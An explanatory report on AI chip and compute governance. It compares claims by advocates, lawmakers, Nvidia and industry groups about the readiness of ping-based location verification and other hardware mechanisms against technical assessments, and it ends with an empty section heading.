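# Why AI policy researchers present hardware and compute governance ideas as ready to deploy

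## What the mechanisms are and what "ready" means

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or controlling access to the computing power it needs. The largest AI systems run on specialised chips, and a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them, so a government can count the chips, restrict their sale and ask what their owners do with them. Governments cannot control data and algorithms this way because anyone can copy them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and researchers, many of them at think tanks, have since proposed building some of the checks into the chips themselves. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports on, verifies or limits what the owner does with it.

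Researchers and advocates often tell lawmakers that these mechanisms are available now or within months, but engineering reviews rate many of them as immature. Both can be true, because "ready" has at least four meanings here, and a mechanism can be ready in one sense but not another.

### Monitoring, verification, enforcement

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into three families by what they do. The list extends well beyond the chip itself to include paperwork and inspectors.

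Monitoring lets a regulator see what the chips are doing. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours, chip type and power use for billing. A regulator with access to those records could notice a very large training run without needing any new hardware. The records would not cover a company that trains on its own chips in its own building, because no cloud company bills it.

Verification tests whether a claim about chips is true, and the oldest method is to send someone to look. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspectors matching the serial numbers in a data centre against the records of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. As an example of how inspections can go wrong, it recounts a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men linked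 to the server maker Super Micro of setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already on their way to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Enforcement mechanisms stop a violation or make it expensive. Export controls are one example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious one called offline licensing. The chip contains a meter and needs a cryptographic licence that covers a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much, it shuts down or slows drastically until the owner obtains another licence. Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons, letting customers pay to unlock functions on a processor they have bought.

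### How ping-based location verification works

The mechanism that comes up most in US policy is location verification, which checks where a chip is. The ping-based version, also called delay-based, times a chip's authenticated reply to a known server to calculate the farthest the chip could be from that server. It is a leading candidate for meeting the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 that would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way to check for diversion. The fullest public account is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

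Before the scheme can run, each chip must hold a secret key that no other chip has, and the verifier must set up landmark servers, ordinary machines whose locations it knows for certain. A landmark then sends the chip a challenge, a fresh number the chip could not have predicted, and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back. The landmark checks that the signature was made with the right key and stops the clock.

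The rest is arithmetic. If the signal travels no faster than v, then in a round trip of t it has covered at most v·t, and since it had to go out and back, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ v·t/2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A 20-millisecond round trip therefore allows 4,000 km of travel, so the chip is within 2,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart.

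Whether a 2,000 km radius rules out China depends on where the landmark is. A landmark in Sydney would rule it out, but one in Osaka would not, because Shanghai is within 2,000 km. IAPS works through the Osaka case with real network timings. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 km of the landmark, which excludes China (though not, strictly, North Korea). A chip in Shanghai has a one-way time of 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 km and excludes neither country.

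The slow reply is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the chip is in China, since a chip in Tokyo on a bad connection could produce the same delay. A fast reply could have shown that the chip was somewhere else. Extra landmarks help narrow down the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

A fast reply doesn't always prove that a chip is within the distance calculated from the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 km a second. Radio and laser links are faster than fibre, so someone with a good enough private link could make a chip appear closer than it is. The verifier can instead assume the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km a second, which no signal can exceed. But then a 20-millisecond round trip shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, and IAPS found in informal trials that chips in their declared locations might fail to prove it more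 than half the time.

The timing locates the key that signs the response, not necessarily the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its current key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone with the chip in a laboratory. An owner who extracted the key could leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the landmarks and move the chip itself anywhere. The method also doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip can answer only once someone has installed and connected it, so the method can't detect diversion in transit.

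### A scale for maturity

Engineers have a standard measure of readiness, the technology readiness level (TRL). NASA devised the scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in operation. Ansari compresses it into four tiers.

| Tier | TRL | What exists | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems | Cloud records, physical inspection, export controls |
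| Near-term | 4–6 | A design that needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | A plausible design without a working prototype | On-chip metering, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to building it | Multiparty control of training runs |

On-chip metering can sound closer to ready than it is because Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and software can access them. Nobody has built even a prototype of a meter that a chip's owner could not falsify. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to carry it. For off-switches, there is a circuit-level design in which thousands of small blocks each stop part of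 the chip when a licence lapses, but nobody has fabricated it. Multiparty control would let a large training run begin only after several governments had approved it with cryptographic signatures. It has no prototype, and there is no agreement on what happens if one signatory fails to respond.

Several mechanisms belong to two tiers, depending on how they are built or used. Location checking is near-term as software but requires R&D as tamper-resistant hardware. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, and Ansari calls it deployable where customers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, so it is one tier lower for that use.

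These ratings come from one author's review of published literature. Ansari did not convene an expert panel, took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, and acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along in private. The tiers measure maturity rather than strength, so physical inspection is in the top tier despite the problem of replica servers. The scale still has a practical use. Ansari explains that a law that relies on a mechanism from the lower two tiers as if it already existed creates a duty nobody can enforce, and that a government that wants such a mechanism should pay for the research first.

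Other reviewers have rated ping-based verification on different scales. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods a government could implement in about a year. They label its maturity "novel", meaning that no verification system yet uses it, and its effectiveness "high", which they say is their own judgement rather than a test result. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also rate it "high", but for feasibility, and allow two to four years to design and implement it. They had in mind a treaty that a well-resourced state might try to cheat on, and even that timeline assumes political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. They say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. How ready the mechanism appears in these assessments, and in the one that put it at TRL 4–6, depends on the use each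 rater had in mind.

### Four things people mean by "ready"

Sometimes "ready" means that a demonstration exists. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, someone has run ping-based verification on H100 chips, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call that prototype rudimentary, but its purpose was to show that the timing works. Demonstrations also reveal mundane problems that matter later. For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), researchers located a rented cloud machine using 169 public network probes, and one probe reported a physically impossible round-trip time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

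Nvidia, which could ship a product, has got further. Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, citing Reuters, reports that by December 2025 the company had built location-verification software and shown it privately but had not released it. Nvidia planned to make it an optional tool that customers would install, first on the newest Blackwell chips. That suits a data-centre owner who wants to keep track of its chips, but a smuggler would not install it, so an export regulator might still need a different tool even after this one is finished.

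Whether the mechanism holds up against a determined adversary depends on who the adversary is. IAPS distinguishes companies that dread getting caught, shell companies that will spend heavily as long as they stay hidden, and states that do not care who finds out. It expects an imperfect location check to deter the first group and probably the second, while states would face higher costs and occasional embarrassment. Ansari adds that opening up thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory is impractical even for a state, whereas a backdoor inserted at the factory would reach a whole production run.

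Tee and Happel tried to close the decoy loophole by identifying a chip without a key. Their method relies on tiny manufacturing differences that affect how the chip's parts race one another to update a counter. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, it picked out the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two. The method is still a long way from a defence because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of just 1% in that time is 29 milliseconds, which is longer than the whole round trip in the example above and enough to hide about 2,900 km. Tee and Happel say the method needs more work, including repeated attempts by others to break it, before anyone can confidently deploy it.

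Evidence of toughness would have to come from that kind of attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* outlines a plan in which a government-funded institute writes the tests without showing them to the company, attacks the equipment, and publishes all the results, including bad ones. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has an interest in looking testable. The design is still sound, but the paper reports no results from it.

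Finally, "ready" can mean that the responsible agency can operate the mechanism. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. They therefore propose that chip manufacturers write the firmware and operate the landmarks, and that exporters or chip owners start the pings when BIS asks. This would spare BIS much of the work, but it would still need people to decide which failed replies deserve an investigation and to carry out those investigations, often abroad.

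The workload for BIS could be heavy. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how to scale the protocol to millions of chips, how to keep false alarms down, and what to do about data centres that stay off the internet for security. As an illustration, if two million chips that haven't been smuggled each report once a month and one in a thousand replies too slowly, BIS would receive 2,000 false alarms a month, on top of any real ones. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to the idea, also warns that without more staff and money, regulators might struggle to stop smuggling even with advanced location verification.

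The H100 prototype is ready as a demonstration, because the chip responds and the bound is valid, but not as a government programme. A working programme would also need two things that more work on the prototype's code would not supply: a central registry of where each chip should be, which Avellar and Grunewald still list as something for BIS to create, and outside auditors, for whom no accreditation system exists.

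### When a claim of readiness is overstated

For a policy promise, a mechanism's readiness is how close it is to working in real use, against the adversaries it is meant for, by the promised date. A claim overstates readiness if it puts the mechanism closer to deployment than the evidence available at the time supports. To test a claim, a reader has to identify which version of the mechanism, which of the four meanings of "ready", which adversary and what date the speaker meant, and then check the claim against that evidence.

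An advocate who says "Timed location checks work on existing chips" is claiming that the technique has been demonstrated, and the H100 prototype supports that claim. For an advocate to say "Timed location checks can stop smuggling to China within six months", there would need to be evidence that, by then, a product that smugglers cannot dodge will have been released and an agency will be able to act on the results. The prototype does not show this, so an advocate with no better evidence would be overstating readiness, even if the scheme later succeeded.

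The definition does not depend on motive. A person can overstate readiness without meaning to mislead, through haste or by repeating a summary of a summary.

Researchers can also disagree honestly about readiness. Avellar and Grunewald estimate one year and Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four, but each pair states its assumptions, and a reader can see that they were rating the mechanism for different jobs. Experts can weigh the same facts differently too, particularly on how hard it is to steal a key, where there are few public tests. The shorter estimate becomes misleading when someone cites it without its assumptions and applies it to the harder job.

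A forecast that proved wrong is a separate case. An engineer might estimate six months for a firmware update and give sound reasons, only for the manufacturer to decline to start the work. The estimate was wrong, but it matched the evidence when the engineer made it. Outcomes are a poor test of such claims because a well-supported forecast can fail through bad luck and a guess can turn out right.

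The same test applies to a mechanism's opponents. An opponent who calls location checks technically impossible, despite a documented working prototype, understates the checks' readiness.

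## What was claimed and what technical assessments found

Of the proposed mechanisms, location verification is the best case for comparing claims with evidence, because think tanks, members of Congress, campaigners, a trade association and Nvidia all made public statements between 2024 and late 2026 about whether it would work.

### The 2024 study

The IAPS study by Brass and Aarne is an early source for the idea that location checks could be deployed soon and cheaply. Its main finding was that using software alone to put ping-based verification on chips in the near future "seems both feasible and relatively cheap". Brass and Aarne estimated that such a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

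Brass and Aarne limited that finding to a narrow use, helping export control officers establish that a chip is outside the restricted countries. They thought a tool for this was probably worth adding as soon as possible. They wrote that the general problem of locating any chip anywhere still had several unresolved issues. A regulator might want to do that to check a chip against a registry or to spot a large cluster that could be training a model, but it requires more precision. They put the method's precision at roughly 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The method can still rule out a country in some cases when the error is several hundred kilometres, though it can't locate a building.

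Even for this narrow job, the paper called itself an initial introduction and said several questions had to be resolved before a solution of this kind would be viable. Deciding where to put the landmark servers was "not a trivial issue", and someone would have to revise the plan as internet traffic changed. Technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate the results. The paper asked chip designers only to consider experimenting on the chips most at risk of diversion.

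The study is fair but easy to quote misleadingly, because its main finding is on page 2 and the sentence about open questions is on page 7. One technical proposal builds on the work of IAPS, and its writers interviewed seven professors for it. Its opening line calls ping-based verification a "practical, implementable solution" without mentioning the near future or the open questions.

### Foster's claim in May 2025

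The idea reached Congress in the spring of 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster said that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, told Reuters that "the technology to do it already exists". Nvidia, however, had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them.

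Foster and Nvidia could both have been right. The chips could sign a message and anyone can time a reply, but no vendor was offering a finished system for exported AI chips. Reuters noted that the technology was not yet in broad use. It gave the example of Google, which, according to two people with direct knowledge, tracks the location of the chips across its own data centres for security. This is good evidence that chips can report where they are, but weak evidence that the reports would catch a smuggler, because Google owns the buildings and, unlike a smuggler, wants the reports to be correct.

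Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a more careful claim in the same article. He said that tracking would give only a general, country-level location, but that this would still help because BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to look into. Location checks would let it separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those worth investigating. This requires much less of the technology than catching every smuggler would, and the evidence at the time supported Fist's claim.

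People with engineering experience also thought the work on the chip would be small. AI Frontiers explained that the chip already has the communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. It quoted Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel: "I don't think it would be that much work for them to do." Petrie was talking only about Nvidia's share of the work, not the landmarks, the registry or the investigations.

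AI Frontiers also reported that Nvidia had acknowledged it would be technically feasible to develop a system to transmit "limited telemetry", including location. Campaigners for the Chip Security Act soon used that phrase.

### "Proven Technology"

The strongest claims of readiness come from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the US non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so it dates from after July 2025. Under the heading "Location Verification Is Proven Technology", the Action Fund writes that ping-based verification can be deployed at scale and is "secure and widely deployed".

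Some of the Action Fund's reasons are better than others. It writes that Nvidia agrees it can implement location verification in software. That is a reasonable paraphrase of "technically feasible to develop", provided the reader understands that Nvidia said only that it could build the software, not that the software would stop smuggling. The Action Fund also points to working prototypes on Nvidia chips, and the H100 trial is fair support for the timing method. Chips already transmit a great deal of data about their temperature and power consumption, which shows that a channel exists, but a chip's owner has little reason to fake its temperature, while a smuggler has good reason to fake its location.

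"Widely deployed" is harder to defend, since Avellar and Grunewald still called the method "novel" in 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund may have had related technologies in mind. In a reply to trade associations that opposed the bill, it wrote that similar technologies have operated for decades, "from GPS systems to network latency measurements". But IAPS had advised against relying on GPS alone for AI chips, on the grounds that it is easy to fake, and favoured ping-based checks partly for that reason. Decades of GPS use are therefore very little evidence of how secure the pings are.

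The trade associations had argued that someone must first validate the technology "at a global deployment scale". The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. The Action Fund is right that the demand would block almost any new technology. But it also accepts that nobody had yet done this validation, although most readers would take "proven" to mean that somebody had.

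The campaign did not need the word, because according to the same page the bill mandates no particular technology and would accept periodic on-site audits, which suit data centres that stay off the internet. Inspectors have visited warehouses for as long as export controls have existed. A lawmaker could therefore support the bill while believing that ping-based verification still needed years of work.

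### Nvidia's software and the industry's objection

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, the optional monitoring software that it had been showing privately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling.

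Before the announcement, the view that Nvidia could build location checks had rested on outside engineers, the prototype and Nvidia's own remark about feasibility. Now the company had built one for its customers. Two months later, ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill and described location verification technology as "existing". GeoComply sells location checks, so it had a commercial interest in describing the technology that way.

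In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill. The SIA called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The SIA was right to call the method new. Whether it was also untested depends on the kind of test. Someone had already timed replies from H100 chips, and an SIA member had demonstrated its own software, so the basic technique had passed at least some trials. But there were few public tests against people trying to cheat, and no government had tried to run the method across a national export programme, so "untested" was fair if the SIA meant tests of those kinds.

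"Potentially infeasible" is the weakest of the three claims. The bill as drafted would have let companies comply through facility inspections, attestations or pings, and companies know how to do the first two. The SIA could reasonably have worried about the cost of covering very large numbers of chips or about meeting the bill's deadline, but those would be objections to the scale and the schedule. The word "potentially" also makes the claim almost impossible to refute, much as "in the near future" does for the other side's claims.

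Some opponents left out the qualifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale", but much of its argument is about what a location would mean. A chip in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for a US company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and the address alone would not reveal which. That is a good reason to think location data is insufficient, but it doesn't show that the data can't be collected.

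### CSET's assessment

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They concluded that location verification would improve enforcement and that BIS could have it at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". In the next sentence they wrote that the mechanisms have significant shortcomings that limit their effectiveness and net value, and that these shortcomings had received too little attention.

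They decided that a location method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then applied these criteria to five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which covers satellite positioning, guesses from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. In an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

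The CSET team compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. This consistency is useful because nobody knows the true rate of smuggling, and a comparison based on one guess would be worth little. However, pings could beat inspections in every scenario and still not be worth the money. All the scenarios also share the structure of one model, so they all omit anything that model leaves out.

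CSET therefore recommended a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It expected the system to help BIS decide where to look by flagging chips that were away from their intended locations, and to force smugglers to spend money on getting around it. The extra cost might deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that the exact deterrent effect is unknowable.

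The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers based such estimates partly on the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, and had to guess how many others exist.

Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET's estimate as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which are more than 1,000 km apart, but not to reliably distinguish one data centre from another nearby. Location checks also wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting time on a chip in an approved building, and an adversary with enough resources could still fake a chip's location.

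CSET did not say who had paid too little attention to these limits. The criticism applies to advocates who called the technology proven, and also to opponents who focused on arguing that the checks were impossible and said less about what working checks would miss.

CSET thought the options for location verification still needed development and testing, so it advised regulators to start with a flexible rule that lets each company choose which form to use. After a testing period, BIS could make one or more of the options compulsory or keep the flexible rule. This approach also offers a way out of the Action Fund's Catch-22, because companies would gather evidence by deploying the systems, and BIS could review that evidence before committing to one system.

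CSET also wanted a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, it wanted a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers. Avellar and Grunewald had proposed that the chip manufacturers operate them. Their plan could start sooner because BIS wouldn't have to find and certify an independent operator, but it would leave companies such as Nvidia policing their own customers.

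### Why the cost estimates differ

"Less than $1 million" and "non-trivial cost" probably describe different systems. IAPS's figure of less than $1 million covers a software-only scheme for several years. Another, much higher estimate assumes 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The number of servers can account for most of the gap. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years. Ten well-placed landmarks could be enough to show that chips in a few countries near China are not in China. In IAPS's example, a single landmark in Osaka was enough for the Tokyo chip. Locating chips accurately anywhere in the world takes far more landmarks. AI Frontiers, drawing on earlier research, reports that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy globally, which matches the top of the higher range.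 It adds that a network aimed at the countries of concern could probably be smaller and cheaper.

The two figures are compatible if one is the cost of a regional network and the other is the cost of a global one. This is a reconstruction, since the origin of the $25,000 is unclear and a different price per server would change the numbers. An advocate who quotes the $1 million should still say that it covers only a regional network, because using it for a worldwide system would understate the cost over four years by a factor of ten or more.

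Servers are a small part of the expense. Even $12.5 million is less than 3% of the administration's $450 million budget request for BIS, and AI Frontiers describes a single smuggling deal involving $300 million worth of chips. CSET's system would also need a certified operator, an up-to-date record of where every chip belongs, and inspectors who can travel. Staffing is likely to account for much of the difference between a cheap demonstration and a programme with a non-trivial cost.

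### What Nvidia told Foster, and what it did next

Two months after the CSET study, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny notes that this goes further than anything Nvidia had said publicly, and it is hard to reconcile with the SIA's phrase "potentially infeasible".

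The account is limited as evidence because it comes only from Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. He said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. It is also unclear what "this" covered. A company could comply with the bill as drafted through inspections or attestations, so "of course we can" might mean that Nvidia could run pings on every exported chip, or only that it could meet the bill's requirements somehow. Still, the story is plausible, since Nvidia had announced its software almost a year before and Foster has the background to follow a technical conversation about chips.

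Nvidia's public position changed soon afterwards. In October it declined to tell MIT Technology Review directly whether Fleet Intelligence could be used against smuggling, and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket". On 30 November it announced an expanded export compliance programme that will require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said this is to "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

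Nvidia's location-checking tool combines data from the servers with the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Location checking was therefore a product with many users by late 2026.

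It falls short of the system that campaigners described, though. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to an operator that refused. The tool relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and not for the older H100 on which the best-known prototype ran. Most of the 100,000 chips presumably belong to customers who installed the software while it was optional. Smugglers who buy through shell companies are a different group, and the estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the 100,000.

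### The less mature mechanisms

Advocates mostly describe mechanisms that nobody has built as years away, which suggests that they don't call everything ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then 4 more years to spread through the world's chips. That estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers, who advocate such mechanisms, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Aarne also co-wrote the IAPS study that year, and Fist is the engineer who spoke to Reuters about location checks. Both have said that one mechanism could be ready soon and that another would take years.

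*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks that the chip is following the rules its owner has agreed to. The paper is similarly open about the difficulties, describing the design as technically challenging and discussing the problems that remain. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) calls for research and development now, arguing that it would reduce the costs and security concerns of future agreements, which suggests that Harack does not consider the tools finished.

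At least one politician, Foster, kept the main hedge. Foster's original plan was to verify chips' locations and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters described the second part as more technologically complex, and Foster talked about asking chip makers "How would you actually implement this?" In November 2026, Foster was still describing that part as a bill for the following year that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

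If engineers began work on the licensing scheme at the start of 2027, and it took as long as Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated for on-chip mechanisms, it would cover enough of the world's chips sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. It might take less time, because checking a licence when a chip connects is simpler than metering everything the chip does.

IAPS was also cautious on this point. It suggested that regulators might one day disable chips remotely, but only "pending the introduction of on-chip governance mechanisms", and its study did not cover the details of locking a chip to a region. The trade press has been less careful. A subheading in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* presents limiting where a chip can run as something established methods already do. This is true for ordinary electronics such as printer cartridges,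 which manufacturers have long restricted to one region. But for AI chips, off-switches that could resist tampering by a determined owner exist only as designs.

The missing caveats were therefore mostly about location verification, the more mature technology. That makes some sense, because advocates can start with a true claim about a working prototype and then exaggerate it, while nobody has a prototype of a tamper-proof meter.

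### How the claims compare with the evidence

The table sets each main claim about location verification against what was publicly known when its author made it.

| Claim | What the evidence supported | What it did not support |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024: feasible and cheap in the near future | The timing method, using real network data | A finished system, which IAPS did not claim to have |
| Foster, May 2025: readily available | A demonstration using parts already in the chips | A product on sale, or one that smugglers could not dodge |
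| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, after July 2025: proven, secure and widely deployed | A demonstration on H100 chips | Wide deployment, security against a determined adversary, or an agency able to run it |
| SIA, March 2026: new, untested and potentially infeasible | Doubts about determined adversaries and about scale | Doubts about whether the technique works or whether Nvidia could build it |
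| CSET, September 2026: feasible at non-trivial cost, with serious shortcomings | A programme that BIS could introduce in stages | A single compulsory method from the first day |
| Foster, November 2026: Nvidia said it could comply | A product, which Nvidia had already announced | A product that had withstood determined smugglers |

The Action Fund's "secure and widely deployed" is the clearest overstatement, because it described something that did not exist. Foster's 2025 claim was loose, but close to the evidence if "technology" meant the technique and its parts. On the other side, "simply not feasible at scale" was too strong when Tech Policy Press published it, and the SIA's wording was misleading given that one of its members had already built location software.

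Neither advocates nor opponents had good evidence about whether the technology would work against determined smugglers. Advocates cited the prototype instead, and opponents took the lack of evidence as a reason to doubt the whole idea. Lawmakers would have learned more from a published attack on a working system than from either argument.

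## How short legislative windows reward claims of readiness

When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said the technology for checking chips' locations already existed, and the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring it. Even Avellar and Grunewald, who favour location checks, later estimated that the work would take about a year. One explanation for gaps like this is that Congress seldom has a real chance to pass a bill on an obscure technical subject, and an advocate who admits that a mechanism needs more work may lose that chance.

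### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why Congress ignores an idea for years and then suddenly takes it up. In the late 1970s he carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy. He published his answer in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. A problem gets attention when a disaster, a scandal or a bad statistic makes it hard to ignore. Specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks work on proposals, often with no particular bill in mind. Politics changes with elections, new committee chairs and shifts in the public mood. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or the politics makes officials willing to act, and someone has to connect a proposal to the problem.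 Windows close quickly because attention moves on or a sympathetic chair leaves. There is rarely time to invent a proposal after a window opens, so people who already have a proposal have a large advantage.

Some windows open unpredictably after accidents. Others open on a schedule, and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the best-known example. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach other bills that might never get their own vote.

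Kingdon thought a proposal had to be technically feasible to survive among specialists, and he described advocates spending years on the details before a window opened. Under his theory, bluffing about readiness can succeed only if the specialists haven't done that work or lawmakers can't tell whether they have.

Later research loosely supports Kingdon's theory. *A River Runs Through It* (Jones et al., 2016) reviewed 311 articles that applied it between 2000 and 2013. The articles covered dozens of countries and many policy areas, but most were case studies, and many used only some of Kingdon's concepts. A case study of a reform that passed can't show how often a well-prepared proposal fails even when a window is open.

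The claim that the three processes are separate has less empirical support. Robinson and Eller (2010), in *Participation in Policy Streams*, studied school violence policy in Texas and found that the people who helped define the problem also tended to help choose the solution. Roles overlap similarly in chip policy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, both warns about smuggling and vouches for location verification. When one group does both, the specialist criticism that Kingdon described may be weaker.

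### Why a window favours confident claims

Suppose a committee's staff have a few weeks to choose what goes into a bill. They want something Commerce could carry out, because a law that nobody can implement would embarrass its sponsors. They have no time to commission an engineering review, so they ask people who know the subject. One advocate says location checks work today. Another says the timing method behind those checks works, but nobody has publicly tested it against determined smugglers, and BIS would need a registry and more staff. The second answer is more accurate, but it gives opponents an argument for delay.

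Opponents do argue that the technology is unproven. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its chief executive, John Neuffer, warned against rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features". If an advocate had also called the features unproven, the SIA could have quoted that advocate.

Proposals that miss a legislative window can face long delays. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, recounts how Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied in 2025 to strip an export measure called the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who championed the measure, returned with another bill a year later. The Chip Security Act seems to have missed the same defence bill. House records include an amendment from its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, dated 29 August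 2025 and apparently meant for that bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). If the 2026 attempt also fails, the act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

The defence bill adds another pressure because party and committee leaders negotiate what to attach to it, and most members then vote on the whole package. Advocates therefore have to satisfy a few leaders, any one of whom may be able to block the measure, so one chair's doubts matter more than those of many ordinary members.

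Short legislative windows give advocates an incentive to say loudly that a mechanism is ready, whether or not it is. The incentive alone doesn't show that any particular advocate exaggerated because of a deadline.

### The Chip Security Act gets its window

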